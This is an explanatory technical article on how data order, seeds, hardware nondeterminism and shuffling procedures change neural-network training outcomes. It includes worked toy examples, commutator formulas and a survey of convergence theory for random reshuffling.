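# How the order of training examples changes a trained model

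## How training uses its data and what can differ between two runs

The data order is the sequence in which a machine-learning model receives its training examples. Training a neural network twice on the same examples in two different orders produces two different models, which will disagree on at least some inputs. A learner that used the evidence perfectly would end with the same beliefs in any order, provided the collection of examples was fixed and the examples were independent of one another.

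The perfect learner in this comparison is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each of a list of hypotheses, and after every observation it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. After one head and one tail, the probability of the "biased" hypothesis has been multiplied by 0.8 × 0.2, or by 0.2 × 0.8 if the tail came first. Either way, it falls to about 39% after rescaling. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, prove more generally that the final probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its starting probability times one factor for each dataset, and a product is the same in any order. This calculation is infeasible over all the possible settings of a large network, so training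 keeps a single setting and adjusts it repeatedly, which allows the order of examples to affect the result.

### One update at a time

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them, but one is enough to show the effect of example order. Suppose a model predicts y as w times x, where w is its only parameter, and is trained on two examples. In example A, x is 1 and y is 3, and in example B, x is 2 and y is 2, so no value of w fits both.

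The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and here it is half the squared error, (wx − y)²/2. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the parameter w changes, which here is (wx − y)x. An update multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate or step size, and subtracts the result from w. In this example, w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has a gradient of −3 at w = 0, so the first update moves w to 0.3. Example B has a gradient of −2.8 at w = 0.3, so the second update moves w to 0.58. The reverse order starts again at w = 0 and takes B first.

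| Order | w after one update | w after two updates | w after many repeats of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.43 |

The cause is simple, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) states it in general form: each update shifts the point at which the next gradient is evaluated. B pulls with a force of 4 on a model that has seen nothing and 2.8 on a model that has already seen A. (For small learning rates the gap between the two results follows a short formula.)

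*The Order Is The Message* adds that order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. The toy problem is convex, but its two orders both reach 1.4, the value with the lowest total loss, only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, they settle on either side of 1.4, as the last column of the table shows. A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many valleys, so a small early difference can send two runs into different ones, and shrinking the learning rate then just takes each run to the bottom of its own valley.

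Training usually averages the gradient over a group of examples, called a batch, and makes one update per batch. If A and B share a batch, the average gradient at zero is −3.5, w moves to 0.35, and their order doesn't matter. In practice, data order therefore mostly means which examples share a batch and the order in which the batches come. Putting the entire training set into one batch would remove the effect of order, but it would take far more computation. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a standard image classifier that learns from 1.28 million images in batches of 256. One full pass over the training set, called an epoch, takes 5,000 updates, and 90 epochs take 450,000. The same number of updates with full-set gradients would need 5,000 times as much computation. So almost everyone uses stochastic gradient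 descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on one batch at a time, or a refinement of it. The usual data loader shuffles the training set at the start of each epoch and cuts it into batches.

### What a seed controls

A run is one execution of training from start to finish. Much of what happens in it is random, or rather pseudo-random: a program generates the "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers again. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main places where two runs of one recipe can part ways:

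- the initial parameters, which the program draws at random before the first update
- the data order, through the shuffle
- data augmentation, which alters each example at random (flipping a photograph left to right, say) to stretch a limited dataset
- dropout and similar methods, which switch off random parts of the network during training so that it does not lean too heavily on any of them
- low-level numerical operations, whose results can vary slightly from one execution to the next

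A seed can fix everything on this list except the numerical operations, so people usually get a second run of the same recipe by changing the seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that two seeds could give test accuracies more than a percentage point apart on a small image benchmark.

"The seed" often refers to several seeds, and it helps to know which of them changed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained sets of language models and averaged their predictions, which helps only if the models differ. They varied the initial parameters and the data order, and found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. So models that start from the same parameters but see the data in a different order differ enough for averaging to help.

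Researchers can also easily vary less between runs than they think. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch itself, the Python language, the NumPy library and the processes that load data. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports the spread of results across three seeds, but the seed controlled only the initial parameters and dropout, not the shuffle, so all three runs went through the data in the same order. The paper discloses this, gives the one-line fix, and argues that a random shuffle would if anything have widened the spread. That is a guess, and Summers and Dinneen's results make a large widening doubtful, since varying several sources of randomness together in their image experiments gave about the same spread as varying one.

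When training a language model, a new seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes. The training software shuffles documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of fixed length, so a different shuffle puts different documents side by side and cuts them in different places. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". A difference between two such runs may not be due to order alone.

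### What no seed controls

Even with every seed fixed, two runs can diverge. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most training, splits long sums into parts and works on them at the same time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the result depends on the order in which the machine combines the parts. Small numerical differences like these between runs with identical seeds are called hardware nondeterminism. They come from the order of additions inside the chip, which is unrelated to the order of the training data.

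The differences start out tiny, but training magnifies them. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of only 0.003% in the output of one operation. In another experiment, they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the machine could represent, and the trained models varied nearly as much as if every source of randomness had been left to vary. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

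*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment that stored the exact sequence of batches, with the augmentation already applied, and replayed it from the same initial parameters. Repeated runs gave identical predictions on CPUs, but on GPUs the parameters diverged within 100 steps. PyTorch has a setting that swaps in deterministic versions of many operations and raises an error for operations known to have none, so the paper's claim that this divergence is unavoidable is now too strong. These versions are slower, by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's test of one library. By default, three of the four implementations of attention (the central operation in language models) that PyTorch documents are nondeterministic when computing gradients. PyTorch also doesn't guarantee exact matches between its releases or between different kinds of hardware, even with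 identical seeds.

### Four kinds of order effect

People say "order matters" about at least four different situations, and evidence about one of them often says little about the rest.

The mildest difference in order between two runs is a different random shuffle of the same dataset. Nobody chooses the sequence, and no example systematically comes early or late. The question is how much the two trained models can differ.

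Placement is different because someone decides that particular data should come early or late. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of placement. The researchers trained language models on text sorted from easy to hard by several measures of difficulty. They then took the text that three of these models had seen up to their best point, shuffled it, and trained again. The shuffled version beat ordinary training on a random mix, so part of the gain had come from leaving out the hardest text. The sorted version still did better than the shuffled one. This comparison may favor sorting, because the researchers picked three cases where the sorted models had peaked early and then declined, and set the cut-off to suit the sorted runs.

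Two runs can also differ in the order of whole tasks or stages, where a stage is a period of training on one dataset or with one objective. A developer may train first on general text, then on instructions with good answers, then on human preferences between answers. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* starts from the observation that the order of such datasets can change the final model, and that trying every order soon becomes impossible. Ten datasets allow more than 3.6 million orders. Benjamin and colleagues wrote their proof with sequential training in mind because, unlike the ideal learner, networks that learn tasks one after another tend to forget the earlier ones.

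Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset that one could reshuffle to test the effect of order, because the model's own behaviour produces the data. The model is an agent that acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns from what happened. A game-playing agent that happens to score early by going left will go left more often, and so collect more experience of the left side of the map and less of the right. Two runs with different early successes soon have different data as well as a different order, so even a perfect learner could reach different beliefs in each.

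The order of examples inside a prompt is a separate matter, because it affects a language model's answers without changing its parameters. In the tests in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this order affected answers nearly as much as the choice of examples did.

### Why "epoch" means less for language models

In the 90-epoch image example, each picture comes up 90 times at scattered points in the run, so no picture is early or late overall. By contrast, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large language models before 2024 made a single pass over their data in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Placement matters more in a single pass, because each document has exactly one position and no later epoch repeats it at another point.

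Developers now repeat text more often because good text is running short, but they repeat it unevenly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 9 trillion. The mix has roughly four and a half times as many tokens from mathematical web pages as the pool does, but only about two thirds as many from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so no single number of epochs describes the whole training run. The team tried not to repeat any category more than about four to seven times. They also chose where in training to place some of the data, holding some small, valuable sources back for a later stage, reasoning that these might have little impact in the bulk of pretraining.

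Zuo and colleagues describe a common practice that blurs the term further. Developers make all the copies first and shuffle them together, so there is no point where one pass ends and the next begins. How the copies are spread out matters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But when they replayed each slice of the data several times in a row, without changing how many times each token appeared, the loss on unseen text rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. They treat a difference of 0.002 as large enough to measure.

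### The decisions that follow

Someone training a model first needs some idea of how much swapping two batches can change the trained model. They then have to decide how to shuffle the data, whether a deliberate order is worth the effort of finding it, when in the run to use the most valuable or most sensitive data, and in what order to run the fine-tuning stages. With a reinforcement learning agent, they must also decide how much to trust a result from a few seeds.

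An auditor usually arrives after training has finished. They have to ask how many runs the reported score is based on, and whether another run with the same score could behave differently on the inputs that matter. They also have to ask whether someone could have ordered the examples to cause harm without changing any of them. Finally, they have to ask whether the developer kept enough records to replay the run, and whether an auditor can use those records to verify that the model was trained on the data the developer names.

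## Calculating what happens when two training steps are swapped

In the one-parameter toy problem, w ended at 0.58 after training on A then B, and at 0.66 after training on B then A. A short formula predicts that gap from quantities measured at the starting point, without training in either order. It works for any number of parameters if the steps are small.

Here θ is the full list of parameters, η is the learning rate, and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses at the starting point θ₀. The formula also uses the Hessian, H, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a single parameter, the Hessian is the curvature of the loss, a single number. If the curvature is 4, moving the parameter by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.4. For many parameters, the Hessian is a square table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope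 along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Multiplying the table by a small displacement of the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient.

### Deriving the gap

Take A first. The update moves the model by −ηg_A. B's gradient at the new point is no longer g_B, because the move has changed it by about −ηH_B g_A. The second update subtracts η times this changed gradient, so the model ends at

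θ_AB = θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

plus terms of order η³. The opposite order has the same first three terms but ends with η²H_A g_B. Subtracting one endpoint from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³

This leading difference is the commutator, also called the Lie bracket (usually without the factor η²). *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* gives a proof that the error is at most a constant times η³ if both losses are smooth enough near θ₀ and η is small enough.

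Suppose loss A is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and loss B is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Both losses have a curvature of 1, and their gradients at the start are g_A = 0 and g_B = −1.

| Order | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, then A | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The formula gives 0.1² × (1 × 0 − 1 × (−1)) = 0.01, which is exactly the gap, because these curvatures are the same everywhere and so there are no further terms. The formula is also exact for the toy problem with w. There, A has gradient −3 and curvature 1, and B has gradient −4 and curvature 4, so the formula gives 0.01 × (4 × (−3) − 1 × (−4)) = −0.08, which equals 0.58 − 0.66.

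In both problems the later example has more effect on the final parameter. When A comes second, it undoes a tenth of the distance B has just moved the parameter, whereas all of B's step remains when B comes second. This depends on the loss curving upwards, as a valley does. If loss A were −θ²/2, a hill with its top at 0, A would move the parameter further in the direction B had moved it. The endpoints would be 0.10 for A then B and 0.11 for B then A, so B would have more effect when it came first.

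The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, but the formula uses only the products H_B g_A and H_A g_B. Software can compute these without forming the full matrix. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* puts the compute for each product at about twice that of a gradient.

The gap scales with η², so halving the learning rate should cut it to a quarter. Sweeney (2026) tested this in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* by fine-tuning a billion-parameter language model on pairs of text domains in both orders. With plain SGD, the gap grew as the learning rate to the power 1.988.

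### Where the bracket came from

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, brought Lie brackets, a standard tool of differential geometry, into the study of neural-network training. Backward error analysis starts from gradient flow, the smooth path that a model would follow if its learning rate η were infinitely small. Real updates leave this path. The method is to find a slightly different smooth path that passes through the points where the updates land, and compare the two. For one step on a loss L, the new path descends L + (η/4)‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is the squared length of the gradient, so finite steps bias training towards regions where the slope is gentle. For a step on A followed by a step on B, each loss gets a similar penalty, and the path's velocity gains an extra term equal to η/2 times the bracket.

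Dherin conjectures that this push is linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. The argument is that flat regions seem to protect against forgetting, and the bracket is the only term of its order that can drive the model away from them. The paper doesn't test the conjecture.

It also suggests that two batches from the same task should have a small bracket because their gradients tend to point the same way. A better reason is that two large random batches from one dataset have nearly the same loss function, and so nearly the same gradient and Hessian, and the bracket of a loss with itself is zero. Gradients that point the same way are not enough on their own. In the toy problem with w, both gradients were negative at the start, and the gap was still 0.08.

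### From two steps to an epoch

With m batches in an epoch, every update before a given batch shifts that batch's gradient a little. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, expand the whole epoch in the same way as the two steps:

θ_m = θ₀ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + terms of order m³η³

The first sum adds up the batch gradients at the starting point, so it doesn't depend on the order of the batches. To first order in η, then, training on the same batches in any sequence ends the epoch at the same point. The sequence affects the result through the double sum, which has one term for each pair of batches, equal to the Hessian of the later batch times the gradient of the earlier one.

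Swapping two neighbouring batches changes one of these terms, and the change is their commutator. Swapping a block of 20 batches from one source with a block of 20 from another changes 400 terms (20 × 20). *Commute Your Domains* (2025) proves the matching result for gradient flow, where the gap between the two orders is, to leading order, proportional to the product of the times spent on the two datasets.

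An epoch of 5,000 updates contains about 12.5 million pairs of updates, and the total effect of their order depends on whether the terms from these pairs point the same way. A million terms of equal size add up to a million times one term if they all point the same way, but to only about a thousand times one term if their directions are random. *The Order Is The Message* estimates that the order-dependent part made up about 85% of the cumulative length of the gradients in each epoch of an arithmetic task, even with random shuffling. It argues that under random shuffling these contributions mostly cancel over many steps. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how far apart two shuffled runs will end, a distinction Sweeney also makes. An attacker can choose an order in which the sum over pairs works against training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues,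 2021) builds its attacks on this idea.

### What random orders have in common

Every order of the batches can be reversed, so batch k comes before batch j in exactly half of them. Averaged over all orders, the pair contributes ½(H_j g_k + H_k g_j). This is half the gradient of the dot product g_j · g_k, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. The expansion adds this term, so on average it moves the model towards parameters where the two gradients agree more.

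The example with θ shows this effect. The two orders end at 0.10 and 0.09, which average 0.095, whereas one combined step on the sum of the two losses would end at 0.10. The losses pull in opposite directions between 0 and 1, and separate steps leave the model, on average, slightly less far inside that range. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation* (Yu, 2025) derives the same tendency for training that alternates between reinforcing good answers and suppressing bad ones. Separate updates in random order favour aligned gradients, an effect that a single accumulated update lacks.

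Adding up all the pairs gives the average second-order term for an epoch:

(η²/4) × the gradient of (‖Σ_j g_j‖² − Σ_j ‖g_j‖²)

Gradient flow on the average loss C already produces the first part. The second part has no counterpart there, and it acts as a penalty. Smith and colleagues conclude that the mean endpoint stays close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss:

C + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖g_k‖²

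On average, SGD with random shuffling therefore behaves as if a penalty of η/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients had been added to the loss. This effect is called implicit regularisation. Regularisation penalties can help a model do better on new data, and this one is implicit because it isn't written into the program. Training on the full dataset in one batch has a similar penalty on the length of the overall gradient. Small batches add a penalty on how much their gradients differ from one another.

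To test the idea, Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 1/512, well below the best value, and explicitly added the penalty to the loss. This raised accuracy on new images. The best strength for the added penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it, which is consistent with the formula.

The match is better than the theory gives reason to expect. The expansion assumes that m times η is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. But with 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, the product is about 24. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty matters in this network, but it can't show that the neglected terms are small.

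Implicit regularisation describes the mean over all orders, so it doesn't explain why two shuffles give different models. Each run departs from that mean by an amount of order η², the same order as the regularisation effect. Running a second epoch with the same batches in reverse order cancels the departure at order η².

### Measuring the bracket for pairs of images

The 2026 blog post *the training example lie bracket* computed the bracket for pairs of training images on a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition. It credits Dherin with pointing out the bracket and presents the calculation on a real network as new. The calculation may have been new for single examples, but *Commute Your Domains* had already used the bracket as a criterion for ordering whole domains of data.

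The measurement showed how large the brackets were and which of the network's predicted features were most sensitive to a swap. The loss was unintentionally a poor probabilistic model of some features. A loss has this kind of fault if, for example, it treats two labels as independent when one rules out the other. The poorly modeled features tended to depend more on order. *The training example Lie bracket* conjectures that the faults in the loss caused this dependence, since an ideal learner would reach the same result in any order.

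If that is right, a large bracket could be a sign, checkable with little compute, that a loss misdescribes the data. So far the evidence is a correlation in one network, and the affected features may also have been harder to predict or had larger gradients. A more direct test would be to correct the loss, retrain and see whether the brackets shrink.

However, a nonzero bracket doesn't by itself mean that a loss is bad. The losses θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2 are the standard way to estimate an average from two observations, 0 and 1. The two orders give different results because the learning rate is fixed. With a rate of 1 for the first update and ½ for the second, both orders end at the average, 0.5.

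### Optimizers that remember earlier steps

The derivation assumes that an update depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. But most training of large models uses an optimizer that also draws on gradients from earlier batches. Momentum updates the parameters using a running average of recent gradients, so each batch's gradient keeps moving the parameters in later steps. Adam, which the image experiment used, also scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

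The same example can be run with momentum that keeps 90% of the old average at each step and adds 10% of the new gradient, starting from an average of zero. A then B now ends at 0.0100, and B then A at 0.0189. Unlike with plain SGD, B has more effect when it comes first, because its gradient then moves the parameter at both steps.

Momentum's order effect doesn't require the gradients to change, so it shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate η and can be much larger than the commutator when η is small. Sweeney proves this for a short window of updates and confirms it by experiment. Adding momentum lowered the measured exponent of the learning rate from 1.988 to 0.998. In a window of 16 updates with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the first gradient has a weight of about 0.81 and the last only 0.10.

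Much of this difference arises because the window ends while part of the last gradient is still in the running average, and later updates will apply that part. At the 90% setting, a gradient has 99% of its effect within 44 updates, so under momentum alone only the last few dozen batches of a long run get much less than full weight. Sweeney therefore limits the result to a finite window and notes that reshuffling can average out the effect across windows.

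The running averages can also be treated as part of the model's state. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) points out that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, then has no hidden history, because its current state and the next batch determine the next state, which the parameters and the batch alone would not. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) found across several image networks that this memory amplified the influence of one stretch of training on the next, and that clearing the running averages between the two stretches neutralised this effect. Clearing them can't remove the ordinary commutator, which plain SGD also has.

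The regularisation result also changes for Adam. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended backward error analysis to this optimiser, where the correction involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the sum of their squares. The correction either penalises this sum or hinders its reduction, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training. With the usual settings, it typically hinders the reduction.

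### Why the formula fails over long runs

The formula uses gradients and Hessians computed at the starting point, and these go out of date as training changes the model's weights. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* measured how quickly this happens, using a planner that ranks datasets by the commutator. At the start of each trial, the planner predicted which order of two text domains would give the lower loss on a third. Over 1,020 trials, it was right 93.0% of the time after one SGD update on each domain, 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50, where guessing would score 50%. With AdamW, it was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 updates on each domain. Training also magnifies small differences, so the commutator at the start can't be used to predict the final model that either order will produce.

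## Choosing how to shuffle the data

To first order in the learning rate, the order of the batches in an epoch doesn't affect the model's weights at the end of it, as long as every order uses the same batches. One common way of drawing data doesn't guarantee the same batches. How the data is drawn affects how much noise sampling adds to training, and so how close a run can get to the lowest loss.

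### The four standard procedures

Suppose the training set has n examples and training makes one update per example.

- With-replacement sampling picks one of the n examples at random for each update, independently of earlier picks.
- Random reshuffling draws a new random order at the start of each epoch and goes through the whole set in that order.
- Single shuffle draws one random order before training and reuses it in every epoch.
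- A fixed unshuffled order takes the examples as they are stored, in the same sequence every time.

In n draws from a large dataset of n examples, with-replacement sampling misses about 37% of the examples and draws some others more than once. The other three procedures use every example once per epoch. Most training code shuffles, but theorists usually mean with-replacement sampling when they write "SGD", as HaoChen and Sra do in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs* (2018). Theorists call the unshuffled method "incremental gradient". Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik point out in *Random Reshuffling* that its order could be anything, including one that an adversary chose.

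### Why covering every example cancels noise

At any fixed setting of the model, each example's gradient deviates from the average gradient, and the n deviations add up to zero. A pass that uses every example once therefore cancels them all. Li (2026), in *Centered Permutation Prefixes for SGD with Random Reshuffling*, gives the exact size of what remains along the way. If V is the mean squared deviation, the accumulated deviation after m draws without replacement has an expected squared length of

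m(n − m)/(n − 1) × V

Without replacement, this rises to about nV/4 halfway through the epoch and returns to zero at the end. With replacement, it is mV after m examples and reaches nV by the end of the epoch.

In real training, the parameters change between draws, so the gradients are computed at different points and cancel only partly. Estimating an average shows how much this matters. Each example is a number a with loss (θ − a)²/2, half the examples are 0 and half are 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The best θ is 0.5. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance of θ from 0.5 at the end of an epoch, once training has run for many epochs.

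| Procedure | 2 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Random reshuffling | 0.009 | 0.104 |
| Single shuffle | 0.026 | 0.104 |
| Fixed order, all 0s first | 0.026 | 0.495 |

With two examples, reshuffling makes the typical error 13 times smaller. Single shuffle does worse because it repeats the same error. θ always ends at 0.526 if the 1 comes last and at 0.474 if the 0 comes last. Reshuffling switches between the two orders at random, so these errors partly average out.

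With 100 examples, most of the benefit disappears. The last 20 updates account for 88% of the value of θ, so examples early in the epoch have little effect on the model by the end. The benefit depends on how far the model can move in one epoch, measured in the theory by the product ηnL. L is the smoothness constant, the fastest rate at which any example's gradient can change as the parameters move. Here L is 1, so the product is 0.2 for two examples and 10 for 100.

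### The Recht–Ré conjecture

An early attempt to prove that reshuffling is better turned the question into one about matrices. Suppose every example has a quadratic loss and all the losses share a minimum. An update on example i then multiplies the model's displacement from that minimum by A_i = I − ηH_i, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H_i is the Hessian of the example's loss.

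With a single parameter, the A_i are numbers. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, using each example once multiplies the error by 0.45, while drawing two examples independently multiplies it by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on average. For any non-negative numbers, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means guarantees that using each example once reduces the error at least as much as drawing independently. In 2012 Recht and Ré conjectured that this also holds for positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues), whose product can depend on their order.

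The conjecture is false. Mathematicians proved it for products of up to three matrices, but Lai and Lim disproved it for five in 2020, and De Sa found a systematic way to build counterexamples, as Zhong (2026) recounts in *When the noncommutative AM-GM inequality holds*. A related version uses the average size of the products instead of the size of their average. It also holds for up to three matrices but fails for six, and *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Matrix AM-GM* (2026) constructs further counterexamples to it.

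Two results from 2026 show that the original claim holds in special cases, both with proofs found largely by AI models. *A Resolution of the SS–RS–GD Inequalities* (Peng, 2026) proves it for a full epoch when every matrix is within 1/(4n² + 1) of the identity. For SGD with L = 1, this limits the learning rate to about 0.0001 for 50 examples and 0.0000000025 for 10,000. Zhong's result doesn't require the matrices to be close to the identity, but it covers only products of m matrices out of n, with n at least 2⌈m/2⌉² (the brackets mean rounding up). With 10,000 examples, that is the first 140 updates of an epoch. There is about a 38% chance that 140 independent draws contain no repeat, so the two procedures still differ little at that point.

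Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have covered only the average displacement from the minimum. Most of reshuffling's advantage comes from its effect on the noise around that average.

### The first proofs that reshuffling wins

The first successful proofs assumed that the overall loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed positive amount in every direction. Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo showed that reshuffling converges faster than with-replacement sampling in the long run. HaoChen and Sra then showed that, for n examples and a finite number of epochs K, the error of reshuffling shrinks as 1/(nK)² + 1/K³. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than the 1/(nK) error of with-replacement sampling once K exceeds the square root of n, which is 100 epochs for 10,000 examples.

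Safran and Shamir showed in *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (2019) that reshuffling with a constant learning rate can't in general converge faster than 1/(nK)² + 1/(nK³). Li proved in September 2026 that it reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the Hessian of the average loss doesn't change too abruptly.

| Procedure | Error after K epochs, ignoring constants | Effect of doubling K |
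|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 1/(nK) | halves |
| Fixed order | 1/K² | falls to a quarter |
| Single shuffle | 1/(nK²) | falls to a quarter |
| Random reshuffling | 1/(nK)² + 1/(nK³) | falls to about an eighth while K is well below n |

A fixed order has the worst rate until the number of epochs exceeds the number of examples. The constants left out of the table can be large, and Li's result with a constant learning rate requires the number of epochs to grow with the square of L/μ. Without the condition on the Hessian, reshuffling's rate slows to 1/(nK²), the same as single shuffle's. Deliberately constructed orders can have faster rates than any of these.

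### Liu's theorem for smooth convex problems

Many convex losses are flat in some directions and so aren't strongly convex. For these, Mishchenko and colleagues proved in 2020 that reshuffling reduces noise when the learning rate is at most about 1/(nL). With 10,000 examples and L = 1, that limit is 0.0001. At larger learning rates, which are common in practice, nobody had shown that reshuffling was even as good as independent draws.

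Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this limit. The theorem assumes that the overall loss has a minimum, that each example's loss is convex, and that each example's gradient changes at a rate of at most L. D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. σ² is the mean squared length of the individual gradients at the minimum, and is zero if one setting of the model is best for every example. For a constant learning rate of at most 1/(6L), the average of all the points visited in K epochs has an expected excess loss of at most

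6D²/(ηnK) + 51 × min{1, ηnL} × ησ²

The first term is what remains of the starting error, which shrinks as training continues. The second is noise, which stays the same however long training continues at that learning rate. The corresponding bound for with-replacement SGD is D²/(ηnK) + ησ², again up to constants. Reshuffling multiplies the noise term by min{1, ηnL}, which is at most 1.

If L = 1 and η = 0.01, then with 50 examples ηnL is 0.5, and the noise term is 0.005σ² for reshuffling and 0.01σ² for independent draws. With 10,000 examples, ηnL is 100, so the minimum is 1 and the bound shows no gain from reshuffling. A learning rate of 0.00005 would bring the factor back to one half, but the first term would then need 200 times as many epochs to shrink to the same size.

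If each update uses a fixed batch, n is the number of batches. The image classifier with 5,000 updates per epoch would then need a learning rate below 0.0002/L to benefit. In practice, reshuffling also changes which examples share a batch, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The extended version, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026), allows any learning rate below 2/L, though the bound worsens as the rate approaches that limit. "Any reasonable learning rate" means any rate below 2/L, since above that even full gradient descent can diverge.

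The extended version adds matching lower bounds. For every learning rate and number of epochs with KηnL at least 1, there is a problem of this kind on which reshuffling has an error of at least a constant times D²/(ηnK) + min{1, ηnL}ησ². A similar construction gives a lower bound for with-replacement SGD of a constant times D²/(ηnK) + ησ². If KηnL is below 1, neither procedure makes meaningful progress in the worst case. So at 10,000 examples there are problems on which reshuffling does no better in order of magnitude, and the missing gain isn't due to a weakness in the proof.

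Most people use the final model rather than an average over the whole run. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the same bound for the final model, with extra logarithmic factors. Their limit on the learning rate is 1/(1024L(1 + log nK)). For n = 10,000 examples and K = 10 epochs, this is about 0.00008/L, which is small but barely shrinks as the dataset grows.

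### What "dominates" means, and why the gain can take many epochs

Liu says one method "dominates" another if its convergence rate is never worse in order of magnitude and is strictly better in some regimes. This compares worst cases over a class of problems, so reshuffling can still do worse on a particular problem. De Sa built an example with four losses and three parameters in which with-replacement SGD eventually reaches the exact minimum, while reshuffling never does. Liu notes that this example concerns the final point on one chosen function and doesn't imply that with-replacement SGD has a lower expected loss at any given time.

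Safran and Shamir state the other apparent conflict in the title of a later paper, *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021). A problem is ill-conditioned if the loss is much more sharply curved in some directions than in others, which makes the ratio L/μ large.

Reshuffling has a smaller noise term only when ηnL is below 1. Each epoch then removes at most a fraction of about ηnμ of the error in the flattest direction, which is less than μ/L. If L/μ is 1,000, removing most of the starting error takes on the order of 1,000 epochs. A shorter run needs a larger learning rate, where min{1, ηnL} equals 1 and the two bounds are the same.

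So Liu's theorem is compatible with the earlier result, because reshuffling is never worse in order of magnitude but may be no better for a long time. Liu's comparison of the best learning rates for each procedure similarly gives reshuffling a strictly better bound only once the number of epochs, K, exceeds nL²D²/σ². If L, D and σ are all 1, this requires more epochs than there are examples. Noisier data lowers the threshold.

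### Reshuffling every epoch or shuffling once

Single shuffle is convenient when the dataset is too large to reorder quickly. A developer can write the data to disk once in random order and then read it sequentially.

When training runs for many epochs, the rates above favour reshuffling every epoch over shuffling once. Safran and Shamir called their 2019 result the first formal separation between the two procedures, but the separation depends on the kind of problem. For strongly convex losses, Mishchenko's thesis, *On Seven Fundamental Optimization Challenges in Machine Learning* (2021), proves rates that match the known lower bounds for both procedures, and concludes that this supports the common habit of shuffling once or only a few times.

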